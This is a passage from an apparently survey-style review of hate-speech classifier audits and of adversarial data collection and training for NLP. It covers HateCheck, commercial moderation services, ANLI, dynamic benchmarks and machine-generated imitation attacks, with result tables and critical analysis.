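Each of the seven groups appears in 421 cases that are otherwise identical. The first BERT model correctly classified 34.9% of the cases that named women and 69% to 74% of those that named any other group. The second did worst on cases that named disabled people, classifying 37.1% correctly. Since the two models share an architecture, the difference probably comes from the tweets they were trained on. Perspective's accuracy was between 79.6% and 80.8% for every group.

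### What it means to pass

A good result shows only that a model lacks a particular weakness, and even that conclusion rests on fewer sentences than there are cases. A typical test of 140 cases consists of 20 sentences, each repeated with seven group names. A model that gets one in ten sentences of that kind wrong would still have a 12% chance of getting all 20 right.

The models that Vidgen and colleagues trained improved from 60% to 95% on HateCheck but did not improve comparably on Reddit posts. HateCheck also leaves out conversations and covers only seven groups. Röttger and colleagues recommend using it alongside held-out posts by real users.

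Perspective's 3.8% score on negated hate is a fair measure of how it handled those sentences, unlike a target model's score on its own round of ANLI, because nobody chose the HateCheck cases for having fooled Perspective. Röttger and colleagues did, however, choose many types of case because earlier models had struggled with them. The overall score also depends on how many cases of each type they wrote, so the scores on the separate tests are more informative.

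Fixed test cases can be rerun years later to see whether a model has improved. But they are public, so developers can train on them, and they don't keep up with changes in language. Annotators attacking a live model can try current expressions, which is why Röttger and colleagues suggest collecting examples this way.

### Five services in 2024

*Lost in Moderation* audited Perspective and moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI with about five million queries between March and August 2024. The audit used four existing datasets. Civil Comments has fairly long comments, and HateXplain has short, mostly explicit posts. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) has posts that often rely on stereotypes, and ToxiGen has machine-written texts whose hate is mostly implicit. About half of each sample was hateful. Each cell gives the percentage of harmless texts that the service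 flagged, followed by the percentage of hateful texts that it missed.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8 / 8 | 44 / 20 | 13 / 25 | 7 / 52 |
| Google | 58 / 2 | 77 / 4 | 50 / 22 | 39 / 36 |
| Microsoft | 20 / 28 | 61 / 10 | 32 / 42 | 16 / 64 |
| OpenAI | 17 / 26 | 41 / 9 | 9 / 53 | 6 / 54 |
| Perspective | 3 / 21 | 42 / 21 | 22 / 55 | 1 / 75 |

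(The audit prints 33% for the hate that OpenAI's service missed on ToxiGen, but this doesn't fit the accuracy of 70.3% in the same row. The figure must be about 54%.)

Every service flagged at least 41% of the harmless posts in HateXplain and missed more than a third of the hate in ToxiGen. Some of the misses come from the cutoff. Perspective's AUC on ToxiGen was 0.83, so it tended to score hateful texts higher than harmless ones, but three quarters of the hateful texts still scored below the cutoff. A lower cutoff would have caught more hate but also flagged more harmless text.

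Jigsaw, which runs Perspective, reports an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99 on its own held-out data. The auditors measured 0.97 for Perspective on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw published, but only 0.70 to 0.83 on the other datasets. This looks like the gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores in the research models. Civil Comments may also just be easier, since Amazon's service scored 0.97 on it too, and 0.73 to 0.79 on the other datasets.

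To test whether the services react to group terms themselves, the auditors replaced only those terms in each sentence with the corresponding majority term. They made 25,738 pairs from the templates of Dixon and colleagues and 9,190 from HateXplain. On a scale from 0 to 1, sentences with the word "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than their counterparts. All five services gave higher scores to terms for LGBTQIA+ people, while terms for Latin Americans often scored slightly lower than the majority term. OpenAI's service showed the least bias. The effect was mostly larger in harmless sentences, probably because hateful sentences already score close to the maximum.

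The swap test shows that the words matter, but they may not explain every error. On ToxiGen, Google's service labelled 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people as toxic, so it flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. It also had very high false-positive rates on texts about other groups, but for some of these, such as Muslims, the swap test found no matching effect. The auditors could not explain why.

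They also estimated how much each word contributed to the wrong decisions. Of the 50 words that contributed most to Google's service flagging harmless text, 26 were names of groups. Two of the auditors then sorted a sample of 928 wrongly flagged texts by hand. Depending on the service, 6% to 27% were neutral statements that named a group, 6% to 9% were counter-speech, and up to 10% were reclaimed language. Of the 1,086 missed texts they sorted, 19% to 28% were implicit hate.

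These are shares of the errors, whereas HateCheck measures error rates. In 2020, Perspective flagged 84% of the posts that quoted hate to condemn it and 72% of the posts with reclaimed slurs. The auditors found no reclaimed language among the errors they sampled for Perspective in 2024, but the datasets may simply contain little of it. They also disagreed with some of the original labels, judging 2% to 13% of the "wrongly flagged" texts to be hateful.

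### Filters on Twitch and Twitter

A platform may combine a classifier with word lists and its own rules, so tests of a service sold to developers may not reflect what users encounter. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested AutoMod, the chat filter that Twitch offers its streamers. They sent more than 107,000 comments from four datasets to private channels, with the filter on its strictest setting.

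AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful comments. On the adversarial dataset of Vidgen and colleagues, it flagged 41% of the hateful entries and 41% of the harmless ones, so its decisions were unrelated to the labels. This is roughly what one would expect from a filter that looks for words, since many of the entries are contrast edits.

Shukla and colleagues confirmed that AutoMod relies on slurs. They took 110 hateful posts that contained no slurs and that AutoMod had missed, and replaced the group names with slurs. AutoMod then caught all 110. They also had a language model write educational or empowering sentences around 20 sensitive terms. AutoMod flagged 89.5% of these on a middle setting and 98.5% on the strictest, although Twitch's rules explicitly allow empowering uses. This test can't be used to estimate how often AutoMod makes this mistake in real chats, because it covered only 20 terms,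 all chosen for being sensitive.

Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, studied ordinary traffic instead, using tweets from the same day as the earlier *HateDay* study. They had native speakers label 540,000 of these tweets and estimated that, on average, 0.29% of the day's tweets were hateful under Twitter's own policy. They tested Perspective, several open models and the language model GPT-5.1, and none could catch most of the hateful tweets without also flagging many that were not hateful. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores, and roughly one in 22 tweets in that group was hateful.

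As in *HateDay*, the rarity of hate accounts for much of this. Many of the high-scoring tweets were offensive but not hateful, and others only quoted or mentioned hate. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that such models are better suited to choosing what human moderators should read than to removing posts on their own.

After five months, 20.4% of the hateful tweets had disappeared. That figure doesn't measure the accuracy of Twitter's classifier, because some users delete their own tweets and a platform can leave up posts that its software has flagged. Tonneau and colleagues attribute the low rate mainly to how little the company spent on moderation.

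### Services that outsiders can't inspect

An outsider can send text to a commercial service and record the answer, but usually can't see the model or its training data. The swap test still works, because only one word changes, but it can't show why that word affects the answer. The group's name may have been common in hateful training examples, as it was in the Wikipedia comments that Dixon and colleagues studied, or the people who labelled the data may have been too quick to call posts that mention the group hateful. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective and likewise concluded that researchers could measure its biases but not explain them.

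Test results can also go out of date without anyone noticing. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without publishing version numbers or a log of changes. When researchers rescored a widely used set of text prompts with a later version, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. The HateCheck scores therefore describe Perspective as it was in December 2020. *Lost in Moderation* ran its first two experiments twice, a few months apart, and got consistent results, but these cover only part of 2024. OpenAI can likewise change the model behind its moderation service without changing the name developers use.

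According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will stay in service only until December 31, 2026. After that, nobody will be able to repeat these tests on it, although Hartmann and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million texts. They point out that Perspective drew much of the criticism because Jigsaw published more about it than other companies did about their services, so the criticism is not evidence that those services were better.

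## Twenty rounds on the same passages: does adversarial training data help?

Adversarial examples can be used for training as well as testing. Kiela and colleagues hoped that repeated attacks and retraining would create a "virtuous cycle" of ever stronger models. The retrained models got much better at the kinds of attack they had trained on, but their gains elsewhere were uneven.

To find out whether adversarial writing improves training data, researchers need a control set of about as many examples, written about the same texts by people who aren't trying to fool a model. Dinan and colleagues had such a set for offensive messages. Three other studies made the comparison more thoroughly, two in question answering and one in NLI.

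### Two experiments in question answering

In this form of question answering, a model reads a passage and a question, then marks the words in the passage that answer the question. The standard dataset is SQuAD. Crowd workers wrote its questions with no model involved.

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned workers to write questions either while trying to fool a live model or without a model. Because the assignment was random, the adversarial questions can't differ only because a different sort of person wrote them. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial test sets, but worse on varied test sets from other domains.

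In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) varied the strength of the target model. Workers wrote questions to fool BiDAF (an older network without BERT-style pretraining), BERT or RoBERTa, and succeeded in 59.4%, 47.1% and 44.0% of attempts, respectively. For each target, the researchers built a training set of 10,000 questions that had fooled it. They trained new models on each set and, for comparison, on 10,000 SQuAD questions about the same passages. The table shows the results for RoBERTa as F1 scores, which here measure how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the correct one.

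| RoBERTa's training questions | SQuAD | NaturalQuestions | DROP | Questions that fooled RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SQuAD | 82.8 | 62.8 | 39.4 | 22.1 |
| Fooled BiDAF | 80.0 | 66.9 | 55.4 | 39.9 |
| Fooled BERT | 75.1 | 63.6 | 52.6 | 38.8 |
| Fooled RoBERTa | 72.1 | 61.6 | 51.2 | 41.0 |

Questions that fooled stronger models helped less on SQuAD, and those that fooled RoBERTa lowered the score by 10.7 points. But the SQuAD column favours the model trained on SQuAD. NaturalQuestions, a set of questions people typed into Google, is a fairer test of performance on ordinary questions because it was new to all four models. There, the change in RoBERTa's score ranged from a gain of 4.1 points to a loss of 1.2. BERT did worse, losing 5.8 points when trained on the questions that had fooled RoBERTa. The large gains on DROP are less surprising, since its questions were also written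 adversarially, against BiDAF.

Bartolo and colleagues think that questions written against a stronger model are less like ordinary ones. In a sample of 100 SQuAD questions, the passage stated the answer to 57 almost word for word. The same was true of 42% of questions in NaturalQuestions, but only 8% of those that fooled BiDAF. A model trained only on the adversarial questions therefore gets little practice with an easy kind of question that is common in other datasets.

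The loss disappeared when Bartolo and colleagues added the adversarial questions to all of SQuAD instead of training on them alone. RoBERTa scored 86.5 on SQuAD, compared with 86.3 without the adversarial questions, and its score on questions that had fooled RoBERTa rose from 26.7 to 45.9. Only about one in ten training questions in this mixture was adversarial. They suggest that the ordinary questions keep the model from overfitting to particular adversarial ones.

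### Ten passages, three groups of writers

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, suspected that earlier projects had stopped too soon. One round may only teach a model about a few odd weaknesses, but many rounds might cover most of what the task requires. Running a project the size of ANLI for twenty rounds would take years, so they used just ten paragraphs from Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly old books, as the premises in every round. The topics include Michael Faraday's childhood, experiments on yellow fever and the owner of a baseball team. Each example was labelled either entailed or not entailed.

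One group of crowd workers wrote hypotheses without interacting with a model. A second group tried to fool a RoBERTa model trained on SNLI, MNLI and FEVER, and that model stayed the same in every round. A third group started with the same model, but the researchers trained it further after each round on everything the group had written so far. No one could work in more than one group.

Each of the three groups wrote 550 hypotheses per round. They worked in parallel at the same times of day and finished a round in about 24 hours. Workers with a model wrote ten hypotheses about one passage, saw the prediction after each, and earned a bonus for those that fooled the model and passed the later check. Three other people labelled each hypothesis, and two more did if the three disagreed. The researchers kept the hypothesis if all three, or four of the five, agreed. As in ANLI, they also trained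 on the hypotheses that had failed to fool the model.

For the test set, three of the researchers wrote 680 hypotheses about the ten passages and five other NLI specialists wrote 320, all without a model. They removed 21 hypotheses because too few crowd workers chose the intended label. On the rest, individual workers chose the intended label 93.2% of the time.

This test is better than ANLI's because it was written without a model in the loop, but it may still slightly favour the adversarial data. The people who wrote most of the test expected training on that data to work better in the long run. They also drew loosely on the categories of inference that Williams and colleagues had used to describe what fooled the models in ANLI.

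### Behind for four rounds, then ahead

For each round, the researchers trained RoBERTa on the data each group had written so far. Hypotheses written without a model gave the highest accuracy for the first four rounds. Then their benefit levelled off, while the adversarial hypotheses kept helping. After round 20, the model trained on data from the third group, which had faced the updated model, scored 84.4%. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on hypotheses written without a model, so that model must have scored about 79%. The model trained on data written against the fixed model scored between the two, and all the differences were statistically significant.

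An adversarial hypothesis cost about twice as much to collect as an ordinary one. Wallace and colleagues still consider adversarial hypotheses better value, because after the first rounds, adding even a large number of ordinary ones did little to improve the model.

They repeated the final comparison with ALBERT, which no one had attacked. It scored 69.1% before training on any of the new data, and 83.1%, 84.6% and 85.8% after training on data from the first, second and third groups. So the adversarial data also helped a model other than RoBERTa. But the third group's advantage over the first shrank to 2.7 points, or 16% fewer errors. Of the 16.7 points ALBERT gained with the third group's data, 14 were available from ordinary hypotheses about the same passages, 1.5 came from having a model to attack, and 1.2 came from updating that model.

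### How the hypotheses differed

In round 20, a worker writing without a model wrote that Faraday's mother was named Margaret, which the passage nearly states. A worker writing against the updated model wrote that Faraday had at least nine uncles and aunts. This follows from a remark that his father was the third of ten children, but the model got it wrong.

The table compares the three datasets. Wallace and colleagues cut the larger datasets to the size of the smallest for every row except the first and the share labelled "not entailed".

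| | No model | Fixed model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses kept | 7,684 | 7,102 | 6,911 |
| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Reading level (US school grade) | 4.9 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Different words | 4,000 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
| Different word pairs | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Similarity to the closest other example | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Accuracy of a hypothesis-only model | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
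| Share labelled "not entailed" | 58.5% | 56.3% | 54.6% |
| Entailed, among those with over 90% word overlap | 54.2% | 49.2% | 47.3% |

Wallace and colleagues conclude that adversarial data is more varied and has fewer shortcuts, and Goldzycher and colleagues cite the study for its finding on variety. The word counts are weak evidence for that finding. The third group's hypotheses contained about 8% more distinct words and 10% more distinct word pairs than the first group's, but they were also 20% longer, which alone could produce increases of that size.

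The similarity scores are more convincing. They measure how many words and phrases each hypothesis shares with its closest match in the same dataset. Only the third group repeated itself less than the first. Workers facing the fixed model repeated themselves slightly more than the first group, perhaps because they reused tricks that had worked, as the English hate-speech annotators did with templates.

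The hypothesis-only scores should also be compared with the score from always answering "not entailed", which is 58.5% on the first group's data and 54.6% on the third's. The hypothesis-only model beat this baseline by 16.9 points for the first group, 13.0 for the second and 15.1 for the third, so the difference between the first and third groups is smaller than in the raw scores. A model that never sees the passages can also learn some of what they say, because about 700 hypotheses concern each one. If many training hypotheses mention that Faraday's mother was called Margaret, the model can label new ones about her correctly without using a shortcut in the usual sense.

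The models that do see the passages could learn facts about them in the same way. The test set uses the same ten passages, so some of the third group's advantage may come from covering more of their content rather than from teaching the model to draw better inferences in general.

### Do the studies disagree?

Wallace and colleagues set out to show that many rounds could overcome the limits Kaushik and colleagues had found with one round. They succeeded on their own test set, but on HANS and MNLI's mismatched test set, all three final models scored about the same as each other and as the starting model. Kaushik and colleagues had found adversarial data somewhat harmful on text from other sources, while Wallace and colleagues found that it made no clear difference.

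This is only weak evidence that adversarial data can't help. The starting model had already trained on SNLI and MNLI, which are far larger, so 7,000 more pairs on ten passages may have been too few to change its behaviour on other text. RoBERTa's high score on MNLI also left little room for improvement there.

The early rounds fit the results from question answering well. Ordinary data was better through the first four rounds, by which time each group had contributed roughly 1,500 usable hypotheses. It is less clear why adversarial data then overtook it, because the number of rounds, the total number of examples and the number per passage all grew together. Four rounds produced about 150 hypotheses per passage, whereas Bartolo and colleagues had about four training questions per passage. If the change depends on how thoroughly the examples cover each passage, hardly any ordinary dataset would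 reach the point where adversarial data is better, but if it depends on the total number of examples, ANLI passed that point during its first round.

Wallace and colleagues used a small set of passages so that models would improve quickly, to approximate many years of data collection on many texts. The approximation is good only if robustness on ten well-covered passages carries over to new ones. The experiment did not test this with other passages of the same kind, so the question remains open. The researchers recommend repeating the study with more passages and other tasks.

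The rest of the training data probably matters too. Bartolo and colleagues saw the largest losses when they trained only on questions that had fooled the target model. Wallace and colleagues started with models already trained on ordinary NLI data, and their adversarial data included failed attacks, which are easier on average. *VAULT* (2025) also mixed its machine-written attacks with ordinary data, and reports that RoBERTa's accuracy on the ordinary SNLI test set rose from 88.5% to 92.6%.

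### When further rounds stop helping

In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) work out what repeated rounds can guarantee under idealised conditions. They assume that training always produces a model with an error rate of at most $\epsilon$ on whatever mixture of data it receives, and that annotators can sample from all of the current model's errors. A majority vote among the models decides each label.

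Suppose the first model trains on exactly the kind of data that matters, and that a perfect classifier exists. The first model errs on at most $\epsilon$ of the data. The second trains on an equal mixture of ordinary data and examples the first model got wrong. If it errs on at most $\epsilon$ of the mixture, it errs on at most $2\epsilon$ of either half. So both models are wrong on at most $\epsilon \times 2\epsilon = 2\epsilon^2$ of the data.

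The third model trains on equal parts of ordinary data, the first model's errors and the second's, so it can err on at most $3\epsilon$ of each part. It shares at most $3\epsilon^2$ with the first model and $2\epsilon \times 3\epsilon = 6\epsilon^2$ with the second. The vote goes wrong only where at least two models do, which gives

$$P(\text{vote is wrong}) \le 2\epsilon^2 + 3\epsilon^2 + 6\epsilon^2 = 11\epsilon^2.$$

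For an $\epsilon$ of 1%, that is 0.11%.

Further rounds might not improve on this. After ten rounds of attack, each earlier batch of errors is only one eleventh of the training mixture, so a model with 1% error overall could get 11% of any one batch wrong, forgetting what earlier models learned. Shirali and colleagues prove that in some cases the vote's error stays at or above $\epsilon^2/8$ no matter how many rounds follow. A more complicated design, which runs several of these sequences and combines their models, can reduce the error to order $\epsilon^3$.

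This describes the worst case, and the models of Wallace and colleagues kept improving well past three rounds. Each of their rounds was also much smaller than the theory's, because 550 hypotheses reveal only a small part of a model's errors. Shirali and colleagues did find a plateau when they simulated the process on SNLI. They used only items that one model had labelled correctly, so a perfect score was possible, and in each round they gave more weight to the items that the latest model got wrong. Over 50 runs, the average error of the vote levelled off above zero. But the simulation only reweighted existing sentences and didn't include the new ones that people can write.

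Wrong labels make things worse. Suppose 5% of items in a two-label dataset have random labels. Even a perfect model will appear wrong on half of them, or 2.5% of the data. If a model makes real errors on another 1%, about 70% of its apparent errors come from bad labels, and a project that collects those errors for training will collect mostly noise. Shirali and colleagues prove that when the share of random labels exceeds $\epsilon$, such items come to make up a substantial part of the training mixture. This is a good reason for the checks that Nie and colleagues and Wallace and colleagues used.

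### Harder training examples for larger models

In *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) tried harder training examples with larger models that are closer to current systems. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 SNLI pairs, then replaced up to 500 pairs per label with harder ones chosen from the rest of SNLI. They did not have people attack a model, so the study does not replicate the twenty rounds. The table gives average accuracy on six hard test sets, including the three rounds of ANLI, and on five easier ones.

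| GPT-4o-mini | SNLI | Hard test sets | Easier test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without fine-tuning | 85.0 | 64.8 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuned on ordinary pairs | 92.5 | 59.6 | 79.6 |
| With pairs it had misclassified | 92.3 | 59.4 | 78.6 |
| With pairs it was unsure about | 92.8 | 61.1 | 80.3 |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on SNLI and lowered it on the other tests. Stacey and colleagues counted a test set as hard if the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored below 70% on it, which may exaggerate that model's drop. But Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy fell even further on the same sets, from 76.9% to 65.9%.

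The misclassified pairs are the closest thing here to adversarial examples, and they did not help. The researchers read 50 of them and disagreed with 54% of the labels, compared with 4% for ordinary SNLI pairs. The fine-tuned model's predictions differed from about 7.5% of SNLI's test labels. If 4% of the labels are wrong and the model's predictions differ from all of those, wrong labels would account for just over half of its apparent errors, close to the 54% the researchers found.

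The pairs on which the model had low confidence had fewer doubtful labels (24%), and training on them raised accuracy on the hard sets by 1.5 points. Nearly all of that gain came from one set about everyday causes and effects, where accuracy rose from 56.2% to 63.7%. On ANLI, average accuracy over the three rounds rose by only about half a point. None of the selection methods brought GPT-4o-mini back to the 64.8% it had scored on the hard sets before fine-tuning.

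## Machine-written imitations of human attacks

Human attacks cost more to collect as models improve, because more attempts fail. In ANLI, the number of tries per verified error nearly doubled after the first round. Programs can generate attacks for almost nothing, but the common methods only swap words for near-synonyms, whereas people write new sentences and copy each other's successful tricks. In *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) trained a language model on one round of human attacks, had it write many more in the same style, and added those to the training data of the classifier they wanted to protect.

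### Training on one round, testing on the next

The researchers did this for both ANLI and the English hate-speech collection. For ANLI, the classifier was BERT-large, trained on SNLI and MNLI and then on the round 1 examples. They trained it further on imitations of those examples and tested it on all three rounds. Rounds 2 and 3 stood in for future attacks, since neither BERT nor the generator had been trained on them.

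Before training on any ANLI data, this BERT model got 21% of the round 1 test set right. Nie and colleagues had built that test set from examples that their own BERT model, trained on the same two datasets, got wrong. So two separately trained BERT models shared about four fifths of these errors. The round 2 scores imply a similar overlap for RoBERTa.

The generator was T5, a Transformer that takes in text and generates text. Sinha and colleagues required it to be no larger than BERT and no better at the task. If a much stronger model had generated the examples, BERT might have improved by picking up that model's knowledge, and the experiment could not have shown whether imitating people helps. These limits also make generation harder, because T5 has to produce examples whose labels are known but which a model about as good as itself gets wrong.

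### Two generators

In direct imitation, T5 learns to reproduce the hypothesis that a worker wrote for a given passage and label. It then writes up to 100 new hypotheses for each training example. The method includes no check that a new hypothesis has its intended label.

The other method, which Sinha and colleagues call imitation plus controlled exploration, steers T5 towards the right label as it writes. A one-layer classifier reads T5's internal activations and estimates which label fits the text so far. Before each new token, the method adjusts T5's weights in ten small steps to lower

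$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \lambda L_{\text{copy}}$$

where $L_{\text{label}}$ is high when the classifier favours the wrong label and $L_{\text{copy}}$ is high when the text departs from the worker's original. With a large $\lambda$, T5 repeats the original almost word for word. With a smaller one, it recombines phrases from several attacks. From a hypothesis about population growth in Nassau County and another about the Crystal Mountain Resort, it produced "Crystal Mountain population increased from 2010 to 2016."

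Such a simple classifier could not label unfamiliar adversarial examples, so the researchers trained it on the same attacks that T5 would later imitate.

ANLI's published error rates imply that only about 1,500 of the 16,946 round 1 training examples fooled the model, although Sinha and colleagues describe all the round 1 examples as having done so. T5 therefore learned mainly how people write when they are trying to fool a model, whether or not they succeed.

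### Results on ANLI

The table gives accuracy as a percentage, and the figures for the ANLI rounds are averages over three runs. TextFooler replaces the words that matter most to the prediction with near-synonyms, while BERT-Attack replaces them with words suggested by BERT. CT-GAN is an older kind of text generator that writes a hypothesis from the passage.

| Added to BERT's training after round 1 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI | MNLI |
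|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.1 | 32.5 | 29.4 | 82 | 77 |
| TextFooler | 24.1 | 27.9 | 30.3 | 13 | 7 |
| BERT-Attack | 35.1 | 29.0 | 31.3 | – | – |
| CT-GAN | 26.8 | 29.5 | 29.5 | – | – |
| Direct imitation of SNLI and MNLI | 22.9 | 28.1 | 29.4 | – | – |
| Steered imitation of SNLI and MNLI | 33.9 | 33.7 | 33.5 | – | – |
| Direct imitation of round 1 | 48.2 | 39.1 | 40.2 | 74 | 69 |
| Steered imitation of round 1 | 50.1 | 43.4 | 39.9 | 75 | 66 |

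The paper's headline gains are from 44.1% to 50.1% on round 1, 32.5% to 43.4% on round 2, and 29.4% to 40.2% on round 3. These figures use the higher-scoring generator for each round, which is steered imitation for rounds 1 and 2 and direct imitation for round 3. The 43.4% has a standard error of 2.9 points, so the data don't establish which generator is better on the later rounds.

Imitating round 1 worked about as well as collecting another human round. BERT trained on the real examples from rounds 1 and 2, without imitations, scored 41.6% on round 2 and 38.4% on round 3. Adding steered imitations of both rounds raised those scores to 48.1% and 42.8%.

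The gains on the later rounds overstate how much BERT learned about inference. BERT started at or below chance (33%) because it shares many errors with the RoBERTa models that the workers had attacked. Anything that makes its errors less like RoBERTa's could raise it to 33% without teaching it any inference. Steered imitation of SNLI and MNLI seems to have done this, as BERT scored about 34% on every round. Imitating round 1 brought BERT to between 6 and 10 points above chance on the later rounds.

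The same row also serves as a control, since it uses the same generator on ordinary data. But the passages differ too, because the ANLI imitations use Wikipedia text while the ordinary ones use mostly captions and short extracts. A cleaner control would imitate hypotheses that people wrote about the ANLI passages without trying to fool a model.

The repaired model also got worse at ordinary inference. BERT scored 86% on MNLI before any adversarial training, 77% after training on round 1, and 66% after training on the steered imitations. When Nie and colleagues trained BERT on all their data together, it still scored 86.0%. The losses here probably come from training in stages, with no SNLI or MNLI examples in the later stages. Mixing those examples back in might avoid most of the losses.

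Sinha and colleagues also tested how many human attacks the direct generator needs. With 1,024 of them, BERT scored 36.5% on round 2 and 36.1% on round 3. With 500, it scored 30.8% and 32.6%, no better than chance. They conclude that about 1,000 human attacks are enough, but that applies only to the generator, because BERT had also trained on all of round 1.

### Why word substitution did harm

Adding TextFooler's examples to the training data lowered BERT's accuracy on round 1 by 20 points and left it with only 7% on MNLI, an ordinary NLI test. Forgetting alone can't explain the 7%, because a model that had forgotten everything would still get about a third right. TextFooler replaces words until the model's answer changes, so nearly every example it adds has a label that BERT would not have chosen. Training on these examples may have taught BERT to avoid the label it would otherwise choose.

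Many of the labels were also wrong. Sinha and colleagues read 100 of TextFooler's hypotheses and found that only 51% still had the intended label. In one example, BERT-Attack replaced a hypothesis that a military unit was "partly recruited from Brussels" with one that it was not a volunteer unit, but the label remained entailment. CT-GAN mostly copied phrases from the passage, which produces correct entailments but few correct examples of the other two labels.

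### What failed to predict a useful attack

Researchers usually judge an attack method by how often it fools the model, how often its labels are right and how closely its output resembles real attacks. None of these measures identified the methods that helped most. In the table, the fooling rate is for BERT after training on round 1 and counts only correctly labelled examples.

| Method | Fooled BERT | Correct labels | BERT's accuracy on round 2 after training |
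|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 98% | 51% | 27.9% |
| Direct imitation | 87% | 39% | 39.1% |
| Steered imitation | 88% | 78% | 43.4% |

TextFooler's examples also resembled the round 2 attacks more closely than the examples from direct imitation did, based on MAUVE scores, which measure the statistical similarity between two collections of text.

Sinha and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between any of the three measures and later accuracy, but they compared very few methods. With only three or four data points, even a correlation of −0.98 between fooling rate and round 1 accuracy was not significant. The results show that these measures can mislead someone choosing between very different methods. Correct labels may still matter, since the best generator on round 2 also had the most correct labels.

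The success of direct imitation is still puzzling, because only 39% of the labels were correct, hardly better than random assignment. T5 may have copied the wording that workers tended to use for each label, even when the hypothesis did not fit the passage. BERT could then have learned to associate that wording with the labels, which would also help on later rounds, where the hypotheses contain similar cues. Testing the repaired BERT without the passages would show how much of its gain comes from this shortcut.

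### Smaller gains on hate speech

For hate speech, the researchers imitated round 2 of the English collection and tested on rounds 2, 3 and 4. The scores are AUC, where random guessing gives 0.5 and ranking every hateful entry above every harmless one gives 1.

| Added to BERT's training after rounds 1 and 2 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| TextFooler | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
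| BERT-Attack | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Direct imitation | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Steered imitation | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

The rise from 0.76 to 0.84 on round 2 is much larger than the variation between runs, but direct imitation did not improve scores on later rounds. Steered imitation raised the score on round 4 from 0.77 to 0.79, but with a standard error of 0.018, that gain could easily be due to chance. The evidence that imitation protects against later attacks therefore comes almost entirely from ANLI.

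Word substitution did less damage here and may have helped slightly on round 2. Half of that round consists of contrast edits, which also change only a few words.

### Attacking the repaired model

Workers had written the later rounds to fool other models years before Sinha and colleagues started, and nobody wrote new attacks against the repaired BERT. People attacking it would have seen which old tricks no longer worked and tried others. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge this and leave new attacks to future work.

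*Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021) did run that test earlier, in question answering. It started with questions that Bartolo and colleagues had collected by having workers attack three models. The project trained a text generator on those questions and on ordinary ones from SQuAD, then used it to write 314,811 new questions. Six question-answering models checked the answers and replaced some of them. The project then trained a RoBERTa model on the resulting data, and after that on the human-written questions.

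Each crowd worker attacked one of four models, assigned at random, without knowing which. Workers earned $0.20 per question, plus $0.50 if the model got it wrong and an expert confirmed it. The error rate below is an average over workers, and the last column is F1 on the existing questions that had fooled RoBERTa.

| RoBERTa's training data | New human attacks that succeeded | F1 on old attacks |
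|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 20.7% | 26.4 |
| + human attacks | 17.6% | 53.1 |
| + synthetic questions | 8.8% | 58.0 |
| + 1.5 million more, on other passages | 12.3% | 57.8 |

Adding synthetic questions to the training data halved the success rate of new attacks, so the benefit of machine-written data can persist even when people adapt their attacks. Scores on the old test questions poorly predicted the size of this benefit. Training on human attacks doubled F1 on those questions but made the model only slightly harder to fool. Adding synthetic questions made it much harder to fool, although F1 rose by just five points. The last two models scored almost the same on the old questions, but workers fooled one of them more often.

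Fixed test sets may therefore understate what imitation achieves as well as overstate it. This may not hold for NLI, because this project used a different task and its six checking models may have contributed knowledge that Sinha and colleagues' rule was meant to exclude.

The result also shows why human attacks get so expensive. A successful question costs about $1.64 in payments to workers at a success rate of 17.6%, and about $2.77 at 8.8%, not including the expert's time.

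### Large models as writers and judges

*VAULT* uses no human attacks and doesn't limit the generator's strength. It starts with a small RoBERTa model trained on SNLI. For each SNLI premise, the system finds similar examples with each label and gives them to Meta's large model Llama 4 Scout, which writes a new hypothesis for a given label. The system keeps the hypothesis only if RoBERTa misclassifies it and three other large models all confirm the label. It then retrains RoBERTa on a mixture of these examples and ordinary SNLI pairs, and can repeat the cycle against the retrained model.

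About 30,000 candidates yielded some 6,000 usable examples for each way of finding similar pairs. The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy on existing test sets. GNLI contains about 685,000 machine-written examples that were not designed to target a particular model's errors.

| Training | SNLI | ANLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 88.5 | 75.0 | 54.7 |
| With GNLI | 89.4 | 77.1 | 57.6 |
| With attacks, labels unchecked | 91.7 | 78.9 | 70.0 |
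| With attacks, labels checked | 92.6 | 81.0 | 72.0 |

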